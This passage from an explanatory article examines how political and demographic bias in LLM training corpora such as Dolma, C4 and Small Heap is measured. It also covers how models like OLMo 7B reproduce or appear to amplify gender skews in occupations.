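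A more partisan corpus also changes which words appear near mentions of particular groups. The study compared five million sentences from each kind of site. On left-leaning sites, "immigrant" appeared unusually often with "detention", and "transgender" with "rights". On right-leaning sites, "immigrant" appeared unusually often with "illegal", and "transgender" with "children" and "school".

### What would a neutral corpus be?

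Rozado considers a consistent political lean in AI systems a serious problem. If most systems share one outlook, he argues, society may consider fewer solutions to its problems, and people may divide into those who trust AI and those who see it as a tool of manipulation. He wants AI systems to be accurate about facts and neutral on most lawful questions of value.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, requires language models bought by US federal agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. A notice from the Department of Energy (2026) tells its purchasing staff about the rules. The memo concerns models' outputs and prohibits developers from "intentionally" encoding partisan judgments, so it doesn't clearly apply to a slant that a model learns from web pages without its developers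 intending it.

Some researchers argue that nobody can build a politically neutral system. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that every response to a political topic involves taking some position, and that even staying silent can favor one side. It recommends approximating neutrality instead. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought neutrality of effect was impossible.

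A developer who samples web pages at random treats them all alike and doesn't intend to favor either political side, but still gets more left-leaning than right-leaning text. To equalize the two, the developer would have to treat pages differently based on their politics.

Equalizing left and right also requires a reference point, as judging under-representation does. An even split might suit American voters, but English web pages come from many countries, and a position that is centrist in Sweden may be left-wing in Texas. Ceron and colleagues mix standards, since their document classifier relies on the vocabulary of American parties and their questions for models come from European elections.

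Some of the skew may also reflect expertise rather than ideology. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that models lean left partly because English web text does, and partly because academic consensus agrees with progressive views on some issues. A corpus with equal numbers of pages affirming and denying human-caused climate change would be balanced but misleading. However, a consensus among climate scientists can't settle whether a carbon tax is fair. Rozado's distinction between facts and values helps here, but many documents contain both.

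Differences in how common phrases are can also distort measures of slant. Rozado found that models use phrases favored by Democrats in Congress more than phrases favored by Republicans, but noted that phrases such as "health insurance" may simply be more common in everyday English than "balanced budget".

Ceron and colleagues would rather developers document what their corpora contain than balance them. They argue that giving every opinion equal room could mean including defenses of Nazism. Documentation would let outsiders trace a model's behavior to its training data, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to the behavior itself. Such a person might reasonably prefer to change post-training, which involves far less text.

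Developers could even out the classifier's counts of left- and right-leaning documents in Dolma 3 by deleting about 43 percent of the left-leaning ones. Those documents are more likely to discuss LGBTQ rights and the representation of women, so deleting them would probably remove text about LGBTQ people and women, which other filters already remove too often. Repeating right-leaning documents instead would avoid that loss but would probably strengthen associations such as the one between "immigrant" and "illegal".

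## How bias in a corpus is measured and where measurements fail

The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents in Dolma 3 depended on what the classifiers missed and on what counted as neutral. Other measurements of representational bias depend on similar choices. A researcher has to choose which groups to measure, a reference population to compare them with, a unit of text, a detector to find the groups, and a statistic to summarize the detections.

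For a measurement of gender, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, used Small Heap, a collection of 50 million tokens from news, Wikipedia and other web pages. Their groups were women and men, their reference was an even split, and their unit was the single word. The detector was a pair of lists with 142 words each, including "she" and "he". For the statistic they adapted the demographic representation score, which other researchers had designed for text written by models:

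$$DR = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left|\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j} - p_i\right|$$

Here $M$ is the number of groups, $c_i$ is the number of words that refer to group $i$, and $p_i$ is the group's share of the reference population. Small Heap has 235,461 female words and 592,243 male ones, so 28.4 percent are female. The score is 0.216, which means 21.6 percent of the gendered words would have to switch from male to female to reach an even split.

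Measuring per document rather than per token can change which corpus looks worse. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, searched ten corpora for words from a list of offensive terms. At least one such word appeared in 17.0 percent of documents in peS2o, a collection of academic papers, and in 13.8 percent of those in OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit. Per token, however, offensive words were about 3.5 times as common in OpenWebText. The rankings differ because academic papers are much longer, so each is more likely to contain at least one listed word.

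Measured toxicity also depends on the detector. In C4, a word list flagged 0.01 percent of documents as toxic, while a classifier flagged 5.75 percent. C4's developers had already used a similar word list to remove pages, so a second list could find very little.

### One corpus, two reference populations

Görge and colleagues also counted words for five religions in Small Heap. The table compares their counts with equal shares and with an invented country where 65 percent of religious people are Christian, 20 percent Muslim, 10 percent Jewish, 3 percent Hindu and 2 percent Buddhist. Gaps are in percentage points.

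| Religion | Words | Share | Gap from equal shares | Gap from invented country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity | 16,725 | 60.9% | +40.9 | −4.1 |
| Islam | 5,416 | 19.7% | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Judaism | 4,227 | 15.4% | −4.6 | +5.4 |
| Hinduism | 724 | 2.6% | −17.4 | −0.4 |
| Buddhism | 377 | 1.4% | −18.6 | −0.6 |
| **DR score** | | | **0.409** | **0.054** |

The corpus looks heavily skewed when compared with equal shares and nearly fair when compared with population shares. Judaism changes from under-represented to over-represented. Görge and colleagues used equal shares throughout, but they accept that some uses call for population shares. I expect a developer who wants a model to know something about Buddhism to prefer equal shares, since 377 words are very few.

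Scores for different attributes aren't directly comparable because the maximum depends on the number of groups, $M$. Against equal shares, the maximum is $1 - 1/M$, which is 0.5 for two groups, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. (Görge and colleagues give it as $1/M$, which is right only for two groups, and their own religion score exceeds it.) Small Heap scores 0.355 for age, which has three groups (young, middle-aged and old). This is lower than its score for religion but slightly closer to the maximum for that number of groups.

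The score also doesn't measure how much text there is about each group, so a corpus with one "she" and one "he" would get the best possible score, zero. Other researchers made a version of Small Heap with many gendered words replaced by neutral ones. Its gender score was 0.145, down from 0.216, even though it mentioned both women and men less often.

### Searching a whole corpus

Counting words in 50 million tokens is easy, but web corpora are thousands of times larger. Elazar and colleagues built tools that count features across an entire corpus and find every document containing a given phrase. Running all their analyses on C4 took about 47 hours and cost an estimated $443, not including the search index. A quarter of that cost came from measuring the sentiment of sentences that mention a gender, religion or race.

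Elazar and colleagues found that most groups appeared in sentences with neutral or slightly positive sentiment, but sentences about Black people were more negative in every corpus tested. An earlier study of The Pile had found slightly negative sentiment for most groups. Elazar and colleagues think the results differ because they averaged sentiment over whole sentences, while the earlier study scored only the words that most often appeared near each group.

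*Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a faster way to count phrases, using an index called a suffix array. Software takes every position in the corpus and sorts the positions alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the text "he said she said", the sorted list is:

1. he said she said
2. said
3. said she said
4. she said

The two entries that begin with "said" are next to each other, so a program can count a phrase by finding where its block of entries starts and ends. Each step of the search halves the list, so searching the 1.4 trillion tokens of RedPajama takes about 40 steps. A count in RedPajama takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The index needs seven bytes per token, or nearly 10 terabytes for RedPajama. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed alternative that makes larger corpora practical.

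*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses such an index to find the longest passages in an OLMo model's answer that also appear word for word in the model's 4.6 trillion training tokens. It keeps the passages made up of the rarest words and shows up to ten source documents for each. Tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

If a model wrote that a nurse "was surprisingly good with numbers", a researcher could search the training data for the phrase and see what kind of page it came from. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The lack of a match doesn't rule out the corpus as the source either, because many pages could express the same low expectation of nurses in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar weakness for code, where renaming variables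 broke up the matching passages and made the true source hard to find.

### Measuring regard in Common Crawl

In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured regard (how positively a text portrays a group) instead of sentiment. They started with 97 keywords for groups defined by traits such as nationality, religion and disability.

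A keyword search finds many sentences that aren't about people. "Blind" appears in "blind date", and "Asian" in "Asian cuisine". To remove such sentences, Udagawa and colleagues wrote a short definition for each keyword, such as "a person of Asian race/ethnicity". They had the language model Mixtral judge whether each of 1,000 sentences per keyword used the word in that sense. They then trained a much smaller model to reproduce the judgments with less compute.

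They used the same approach for regard. Mixtral labeled sentences as positive, negative or neutral toward the group, and they trained a second small model on the labels. For example, "Our female guide was calm, competent and interesting" is positive, while a police description of a white woman's height and weight is neutral.

The two small models performed reasonably well on the available tests. The word-meaning model's agreement with Mixtral averaged 0.59, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For a few keywords, human annotators agreed with each other and with the models at similar levels, between 0.56 and 0.70. The regard model scored 0.91 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure, or 0.82 when every category counted equally. However, Mixtral also supplied the test labels for regard, so the high score shows that the small model imitates Mixtral well but doesn't show whether people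 would agree with either model.

Udagawa and colleagues applied both models to sentences from more than three million English documents in Common Crawl, with up to 100,000 sentences per group. To find words linked to a group in a particular light, they computed

$$\min\left(\frac{p(w \mid a)}{\text{mean}_{a'}\,p(w \mid a')},\; \frac{p(r \mid w,a)}{\text{mean}_{r'}\,p(r' \mid w,a)}\right)$$

where $w$ is a word, $a$ is a group and $r$ is a regard label. The left term is high if the word appears more often with this group than with comparable groups. The right term is high if sentences that contain both tend to have that label. Suppose a word is six times as common near "white" as near the average racial term, and 90 percent of those sentences are negative. The average share of the three labels is always one third, so the right term is 2.7, and so is the score.

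Ranking words by frequency alone produced mostly uninformative words for Arab people, such as "Palestinian" and "Syrian". Adding regard produced positive words such as "generosity" and "hospitality" and negative ones such as "terrorist" and "bomb". Among the 500 highest-ranked words for each nationality, the combined method recovered 47 percent of the negative stereotypes in SeeGULL, an existing collection of stereotypes about nationalities, compared with 25 percent for frequency alone.

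Surprisingly, white people had the highest share of negative sentences of any racial group, at over 20 percent. Typical words included "supremacist" and "racists". Writers seldom mention that someone is white, but they have good reason to do so in a story about a racist attack, which probably explains much of this result. Regard scores cover only people whose race the writer mentions.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. The words most associated with negative regard for Black people include "fatally", "cops", "shot" and "breathe", which suggest reports of police killings. Black people are often the victims in such reports, so the classifier may be mislabeling descriptions of harm to a group as low opinions of it.

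As a remedy, Udagawa and colleagues propose deleting negative sentences until they make up at most 1 percent of the sentences about each group. In their test, "supremacist" became about a fifth as likely in a sentence about white people, and "terrorist" about half as likely in one about Arab people. Positive words stayed as common or became slightly more common.

If 20,000 of 100,000 sentences about white people are negative, cutting the negative share to 1 percent would mean deleting about 19,200 negative sentences, including accurate reports of racist violence. Setting the limit at the average rate across groups would reduce the imbalance while keeping far more text. Udagawa and colleagues didn't train a model on the reduced text, so they don't know whether either approach would change what a model writes.

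### Detecting stereotypes instead

A text can express negative regard without making a claim about a group as a whole. Görge and colleagues looked for explicit stereotypes, such as statements that members of a group share a trait. One language model flagged possible stereotypes, and a larger one identified features of the wording, such as how strongly the sentence generalizes. A formula then combined these features into a score from 0 to 1.

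Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of text. The flagging step was right on 93.4 percent of 237 simple sentences from StereoSet, but on only 68.7 percent of 134 sentences from Small Heap. Adding the scores raised the Small Heap figure to 79.9 percent. ALBERT-V2, an older classifier trained partly on StereoSet, fell from 93.4 to 58.2 percent. The Small Heap sentences were harder than average because Görge and colleagues chose many on which detectors disagreed. Even so, a detector's accuracy on sentences written for a test is weak evidence of how it will perform on web text.

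### Correcting for a detector's errors

If people check a sample of what a detector flags, researchers can correct the count. They need the detector's precision, the share of flagged items that are right, and its recall, the share of true items that it flags:

$$\text{estimated true count} = \text{flagged count} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Deas and colleagues published figures for C4 that allow the precision half of this correction. Their dialect classifier gave 60,204 documents a probability of at least 0.5 of being in African American Language (AAL). Annotators then checked a sample of the documents for any recognizable AAL features.

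| Classifier's probability | Documents flagged | Confirmed in sample | Estimated true documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% | 18,743 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% | 4,687 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% | 1,585 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% | 285 |
| 0.9 or more | 120 | 23.0% | 28 |
| **Total** | **60,204** | **42.1%** | **25,328** |

About 25,300 of the flagged documents, or 42 percent, probably contain AAL features. This estimate weights each band separately because the annotators' sample didn't resemble the corpus. The lowest band holds 70 percent of the flagged documents but supplied only about a tenth of the sample. Applying the sample's overall confirmation rate, about 34 percent, to all the flagged documents would give roughly 20,500. Because the sample is small, the weighted estimate is uncertain by about 4,000 documents in either direction.

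The classifier was wrong more often when its confidence scores were higher. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms or names of artists such as Lil Wayne, which contain words typical of African American Language (AAL) but none of its grammar. Earlier studies often used a threshold of 0.8 to reduce errors, but in C4 that would leave only 1,042 documents, of which about 30 percent would be correctly identified as AAL.

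The correction doesn't account for recall, because the annotators didn't look for AAL in documents that the classifier had labeled as something else. If the classifier found only half of the AAL documents, the true number would be about 50,700. The correction also doesn't cover documents for which AAL was the most likely label but had a probability below 0.5. These make up most of the 280,604 documents used for the C4 figure reported earlier.

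Errors can also reverse a comparison between corpora. Elazar and colleagues counted email addresses and checked a sample of the matches by hand. They found 46.2 million matches in The Pile and 35.2 million in RedPajama, but only 43 percent of the sampled matches in The Pile were real addresses, while all of those in RedPajama were. The corrected count for The Pile was 19.9 million, far below RedPajama's. Deas and colleagues had people check the AAL labels only in C4, so small differences between the other corpora in their study may not be real.

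### Errors that are harder to correct

Some keywords used to find mentions of a social group usually mean something else. "Straight" can describe a person's sexuality, but it more often describes a line, a face or a poker hand. If only 2 percent of the sentences with "straight" are about sexuality, the words most associated with it will describe geometry and card games, however large the corpus is. "Black" causes the same problem to a lesser degree. Elazar and colleagues avoided much of it by searching for phrases such as "Black woman" and "Black people", though this misses sentences that name a person's race in other ways.

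Counting words for an age group misses people whose age group the text doesn't mention. Görge and colleagues found 42,281 words for young people in Small Heap, 12,101 for old people and 6,977 for middle-aged people. English has few words that refer only to middle age, but when Görge and colleagues tested lists of equal length, they got almost the same score, which shows that the length of the lists wasn't the cause. The corpus may still contain plenty of text about middle-aged people, because writers seldom describe a 45-year-old engineer as middle-aged. Finding that text would require other evidence, such as dates of birth.

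Rare words make association scores unstable. In the earlier example of a million sentences, "she" appears in one sentence out of ten. If "farrier" (someone who shoes horses) appears in only five sentences, "she" would appear by chance in an average of 0.5 of them. One sentence with both words gives a PMI of 1, and none gives minus infinity, so a single sentence determines whether the job looks female or male. Udagawa and colleagues reduced this problem by considering only words that were common near every group they compared, but this excludes words that writers use almost only about one group.

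Annotators may disagree because the task is hard or because they have different views. Most of the agreement figures here are a measure called Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often two annotators agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If each calls 90 percent of texts harmless, they will agree on 82 percent by chance. Actual agreement of 84 percent then gives a kappa of only 0.11, even though it sounds high.

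Deas and colleagues wanted each annotator's own view of stereotypes, so they did not define the term in detail. Their annotators agreed on stereotypes no better than chance. Averaging such ratings hides the disagreement, and a classifier trained on the averages would score texts as if the annotators had agreed. Reporting how many annotators objected to each text would be more informative.

Detectors can also treat groups differently. Deas and colleagues' dialect classifier was trained on Twitter posts, and annotators found other varieties among the texts it labeled as AAL, including a passage in Hawaiian Creole. Language models used as annotators, such as Mixtral, are also trained on web text. If Mixtral reproduces the assumptions about a group found in that text, it may rate a sentence that slights the group as neutral, and the corpus will look fairer than it is.

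### Do bias scores predict harm?

A bias score can be accurate and still fail to predict how a system treats people. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2021) compared association scores for English and Spanish word embeddings with the errors of systems that used them to detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun referred to. It found no reliable relationship between the scores and the errors, so a developer who lowered an embedding's bias score couldn't assume that the finished system would be fairer.

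One reply is that association scores describe text, and a description can be useful even if it predicts nothing about a later system. The systems tested also learned from additional labeled examples, which could have introduced or hidden biases. Both points are fair, but making them means giving up the claim that a lower score means less harm. The experiments also predate today's language models, so they don't show whether corpus statistics predict what those models write.

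Tests of the models themselves have problems too. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) found that many items in StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two similar tests had unclear stereotypes, faulty grammar or comparisons that made no sense. The title refers to one such confusion, between stereotypes about Norwegian people and statements about Norwegian salmon.

Bad items can skew a test's score as well as add noise. Suppose 30 percent of the pairs in a test are meaningless, and a model prefers the stereotyped sentence in 70 percent of the valid ones. If it chooses at random in the rest, its score will be 64 percent, which understates the bias but still shows a preference for stereotyped sentences. But if the stereotyped sentences in the bad pairs happen to use more common wording, the model might prefer them 80 percent of the time and score 73 percent, which overstates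 the bias in a way that adding more items wouldn't fix.

A better response is to remove the bad items, as Görge and colleagues did when they used StereoSet to test their stereotype detector. They also dropped its anti-stereotypes, on the grounds that artificially reversed stereotypes don't resemble ordinary text that is free of stereotypes.

Their own experiment with models shows how much results depend on the test and the comparison. They deleted strongly stereotyped sentences from Small Heap and changed male words to female ones in about 80,000 others, which lowered the gender score from 0.216 to 0.080. They then further trained three existing models on the edited text. They also trained copies of the models on a similar amount of unedited text, which many earlier studies did not do. The table shows the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B. The ideal score is zero on every test except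 CrowS-Pairs, where it is 0.5.

| Test | Before extra training | After unedited text | After edited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.641 | 0.603 | 0.625 |
| BBQ | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.077 |
| RedditBias | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.55 |
| Stereotypically female jobs | 0.211 (female) | 0.100 (female) | 0.245 (female) |
| Stereotypically male jobs | 0.290 (male) | 0.304 (male) | 0.026 (female) |

Training on the edited text seems to have reduced bias on all three established tests relative to the original model, but training on the unedited text reduced it more. The improvement therefore can't be credited to the editing, though a study that didn't test the unedited text would have reported that the editing worked.

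The last two rows come from a simpler test, in which the model completed sentences such as "The nurse is a" 2,000 times. The editing had a clear effect here, almost eliminating the male skew for stereotypically male jobs but increasing the female skew for stereotypically female jobs. That fits how Görge and colleagues edited the text, adding female words but no male ones. They couldn't have predicted the larger female skew from the demographic representation score, which counts how many female words a corpus has but not which jobs they appear beside.

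## How frequencies in text become preferences in a model

When Görge and colleagues added female words to a corpus, the largest model they trained on it named more women in typically male jobs. Pre-training should shift a model in that direction because the training loss (cross-entropy) is lowest when the model's predictions match the proportions in the text, as in the earlier nurse example.

To see why, suppose "he" follows "the mechanic said that" nine times out of ten in a corpus, and "she" follows it the rest of the time. If a model gives "he" a probability of $q$ and "she" the rest, its average loss is

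$$L(q) = -0.9\log q - 0.1\log(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve is $-0.9/q + 0.1/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q = 0.9$. Raising $q$ to 0.99 increases the loss from 0.325 to 0.470, so training discourages exaggerating the skew as well as ignoring it.

The same holds for any number of possible next words. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, splits the loss into two parts:

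$$\text{loss} = H(\hat p) + \text{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, q)$$

Here $\hat p$ stands for the frequencies in the text and $q$ for the model's predictions. The entropy $H$ depends only on the text, so training can't change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictions are from the frequencies and is zero only when they match in every context. After "She is excellent at her role as a", a model with zero divergence would give "doctor", "lawyer" and "mother" each a probability equal to its frequency after that phrase in the corpus.

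Real models only approximate this ideal, but there is reason to expect base models to come close. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that if a model consistently gave likely text too much probability, scaling those probabilities down would lower the loss, so training would tend to correct this. The base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning answers it rated 70 percent likely were right about 70 percent of the time. After reinforcement learning, which doesn't minimize this loss, it was less well calibrated.

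### From probabilities to words

Software generates text by picking one token at a time from the model's probabilities, which is called decoding. The table shows how often the mechanic would be "he" under five common decoding rules if "he" and "she" were the only options.

| Decoding rule | Share of "he" |
|---|---|
| Sample in proportion to the probabilities | 90% |
| Sample from the 40 likeliest tokens (top-k) | 90% |
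| Sample at a temperature of 0.7, which favors likely tokens | 96% |
| Sample from the fewest tokens whose probabilities add up to 0.9 (top-p) | 100% |
| Always take the likeliest token | 100% |

A model that has learned the corpus's proportions perfectly can therefore still produce only male mechanics if it always picks the likeliest token. That rule is also the most accurate, as in the earlier case of guessing a nurse's pronoun. Sampling keeps the corpus's ratio, and Taori and Hashimoto (2022) argue in *Data Feedback Loops* that it also limits how far a skew grows when later models train on earlier models' output.

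In *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020) measured how much of a model's exaggerated gender skew comes from having to pick a single answer. Their model labeled the activity and the people in photographs. On average, its top choices exaggerated the gender skew of the training labels by 9.7 percentage points, but the probabilities behind those choices exaggerated it by only 3.2. After the team corrected the probabilities, the top choices still exaggerated the skew by 6.7 points, so picking a single answer probably accounts for about two thirds of the effect. An ideal model's probabilities wouldn't exaggerate the skew at all. Jia and colleagues suspect that their model's did because of overfitting, in which a model becomes too confident about patterns in its training examples, but they leave the cause open.

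### Sentences the corpus never contained

Most long passages occur in a corpus once or not at all, so a model can't look up what usually follows them. Counting shorter phrases isn't enough either. Kalai and colleagues give the example "She lost it and was completely out of", which should continue with "her mind". A model that uses only the last two words, "out of", can't distinguish this sentence from the same one about a man, and will get at least half of such cases wrong.

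Language models instead convert the whole context into a list of numbers, like a word embedding, and use that list to calculate a score for each possible next token. Contexts with similar lists get similar predictions, even if one of them never appeared in the training text. Suppose a corpus never contains "the farrier said that", and the model's list for this context is halfway between its lists for "the mechanic said that", where the odds of "he" are 9 to 1, and "the rider said that", where they are even. The logarithm of the odds is a linear function of the list, so it is also halfway between the other two. The odds of "he" for the farrier are therefore $\sqrt{9 \times 1} = 3$ to 1, a probability of 75 percent.

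Experiments suggest that language models learn from both how often phrases occur and how similar their contexts are. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) built prediction rules from counts of short phrases in the training text. The best rules picked the same next token as the model 79 percent of the time on simple children's stories and 68 percent of the time on Wikipedia. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) trained transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, on artificial languages. The transformers did worse than simple counting when each context had its own arbitrary probabilities, but learned well when the probabilities came from representations shared across contexts. A model may therefore misjudge an occupation's gender ratio when similar occupations have different ratios, even if the corpus has the right one.

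### Occupations in Dolma and OLMo

In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024; final version 2026), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues compared OLMo 7B, an early open model, with Dolma, its training corpus. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved up to 100,000 Dolma documents and counted how often words such as "she" and "he" appeared in the same sentence as the occupation.

Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8 percent.

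They then tested the base model and two post-trained versions. OLMo 7B SFT was further trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). OLMo 7B Instruct was also trained on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. For each occupation, the team used 23 prompts: 13 neutral, 5 flattering and 5 unflattering. With four decoding settings and 50 responses per combination, they collected just over three million responses. They kept only those whose gendered words were all male or all female.

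Their main measure is the stereotypical association score. If $f_o$ is the female share for occupation $o$ and the reference is an even split, the score for $n$ occupations is

$$\text{STA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{o}\left|f_o - 0.5\right|$$

The score runs from 0, when every occupation is evenly split, to 0.5, when every occupation is all male or all female. A score of 0.25 means an average split of 75 to 25, in either direction. The table also shows the average change in women's share compared with Dolma.

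| Text | Association score | Change in women's share (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | |
| OLMo 7B (base) | 0.35 | −8.5 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 0.21 | +10.5 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 0.25 | +27.1 |

After post-training, OLMo 7B Instruct over-represents women in most occupations, while Dolma under-represents them. The two have the same score because the formula ignores direction, so a move from 25 percent women to 75 percent leaves the score unchanged. In architecture and engineering, the published figures imply that women's share was about 19 percent in Dolma, 12 percent in the base model's responses and 70 percent in OLMo 7B Instruct's.

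However, the occupations stayed in much the same order when ranked by women's share. That share rose least in construction and in installation and repair, so the jobs most associated with men in Dolma still had some of the lowest shares of women in the post-trained models' responses.

The post-training data only partly explain the shift. In the fine-tuning examples for OLMo 7B SFT, 61 percent of the pairings of gender and occupation were still male, though this was more balanced than in Dolma. The preferred answers used for OLMo 7B Instruct also skewed male, but less than the rejected ones. Preference training makes a model favor whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, rather than match the proportions in the preferred answers, so it could raise women's share above that in either set.

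### Comparing text, models and the workforce

Thaler and colleagues also compared Dolma and the models with US labor statistics. Women's share was lower in Dolma than in the workforce for most occupations, and lower still in the base model's responses. The share in OLMo 7B SFT's responses was closer to the workforce figure, and the share in OLMo 7B Instruct's responses exceeded it for most occupations.

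Comparing a corpus with the workforce tests whether the text accurately reflects society, within the limits discussed earlier. Comparing a model with its corpus shows whether the model reproduces the skew in its training text, accurate or not. Comparing a model with the workforce shows how distorted a picture its users get, but not whether the distortion came from the corpus, post-training or the prompt.

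Comparing a model's output with its training corpus can lead to a different conclusion than comparing it with the real workforce. Suppose 10 percent of a country's mechanics are women, but women are 20 percent of the mechanics in the corpus and 10 percent of those in the model's stories. The model has exaggerated the corpus's skew toward men, and its stories now match the workforce.

A model's choices can also be compared with public opinion. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) tested four models from early 2023 on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers. The models' choices matched people's beliefs about whether men or women usually do each job more closely than they matched US labor statistics. This is roughly what learning from text would produce, since people's beliefs shape what they write.

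### Did the base model amplify the skew?

A model amplifies a skew when its output is more skewed than its training text. OLMo 7B's base model seems to amplify the skew in Dolma, since its association score is 0.10 higher than the corpus's. A model that matched the training distribution exactly and sampled its words from it would not do this, so either OLMo departs from that ideal or the comparison is misleading.

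Decoding is one possible explanation. All four of the team's decoding settings sampled tokens rather than always taking the most likely one. Decoding settings and prompts together explained less than 3 percent of the variation in women's share. That rules out a large effect but not a modest one, because most of the variation is between occupations. If women's share had a standard deviation of 20 points, a factor that explained 3 percent of the variance could have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, which isn't trivial compared with an average drop of 8.5 points.

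Long responses could also drift from the corpus. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) notes that a model continues real text during training but its own words when it writes, so errors accumulate. A model could predict each next word well and still produce passages whose frequencies don't match the corpus.

Some amplification may be real. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) shows mathematically how attention, the part of a transformer that weighs earlier tokens, can turn small differences in frequency into large differences in output. But it analyzes systems that recommend products or videos, and nobody has shown that the same process explains gender skews in text.

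### A warning from image models

Prompts that differ from the training text can also make a model seem to amplify a bias that it only reproduces. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on captioned images from the web. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared women's share of these images with women's share of the training images whose captions named the occupation. On average, the share in the generated images was 12.57 percentage points further from an even split than the share in the training images.

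However, about 60 percent of the captions stated a gender, while the prompts never did. Captions also tended to state a person's gender when it departed from the expected default. Gender appeared in 68 percent of captions for female mechanics, compared with 30 percent for male mechanics.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 images of mechanics, 200 of them women, and the captions state gender for 68 percent of the women and 30 percent of the men. That leaves 64 women and 560 men whose captions don't mention gender. Women are then 20 percent of all the mechanics but about 10 percent of those with neutral captions. A model that accurately learned which images go with neutral captions would draw women about 10 percent of the time for a neutral prompt, and would appear to have halved their share.

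Seshadri and colleagues made the comparison fairer in several ways.

| Comparison | Apparent amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions that closely resemble the prompts | 6.76 |
| Only captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is partly guaranteed, because a caption with the words "female mechanic" specifies the gender of the person to draw. For captions that don't state gender, the figure was 2.05 points. With both conditions applied, amplification was still statistically significant for two of the four prompts. The mismatch therefore accounted for most, but perhaps not all, of the apparent amplification.

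Thaler and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness. They gave the base model neutral openings such as "On a typical day, the mechanic", but their Dolma counts include sentences about a "female mechanic". They also counted Dolma text and model responses differently. "The nurse kissed her husband" adds one female and one male word to the Dolma counts, but they would have discarded a response with both words.

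A difference in counting method alone could create apparent amplification. Suppose 100 sentences about mechanics include 70 with one male word, 10 with one female word and 20 with one of each. Counting gendered words gives 90 male and 30 female, so 25 percent are female. Counting only single-gender sentences gives 70 male and 10 female, which halves the female share to 12.5 percent with the same text and no model involved.

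The evidence that OLMo 7B reproduces Dolma's gender skew is much stronger than the evidence that it amplifies that skew. Women's share in the base model's responses correlated strongly with their share in Dolma, whatever the prompt or decoding setting. A fairer test of amplification would take neutral sentence openings from Dolma, have the model complete them, and count gendered words in the original and generated endings by the same rule.

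### Three ways to score the same change

The choice of measure can also reverse a result. Thaler and colleagues subtract women's share in the corpus from their share in the output. Seshadri and colleagues measure how much further the output is from an even split than the corpus is. Jia and colleagues measure how far the output has moved toward the corpus's majority gender. The table applies all three formulas to two invented occupations.

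| Women's share, corpus to output | Thaler and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 20% | −10 | +10 | +10 |
| 30% to 70% | +40 | 0 | −40 |

In each formula, a positive number means amplification. For the second occupation, the formulas give strong amplification, no change and a strong reduction. Seshadri and colleagues avoid the misleading zero by leaving out occupations whose majority gender switches between the corpus and the output. Doing this for post-trained models would exclude many of the most interesting cases, so reporting women's share in both the corpus and the output is safer.

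### Newer models lean toward women

Such reversals are now common. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) had ten models write stories about people in 106 occupations, and typically 65 to more than 80 percent of the characters were female. Women made up at least 80 percent of the characters in 35 occupations, and men did so in five. On average, every model wrote fewer men than either US labor statistics or people's stereotypes would suggest.

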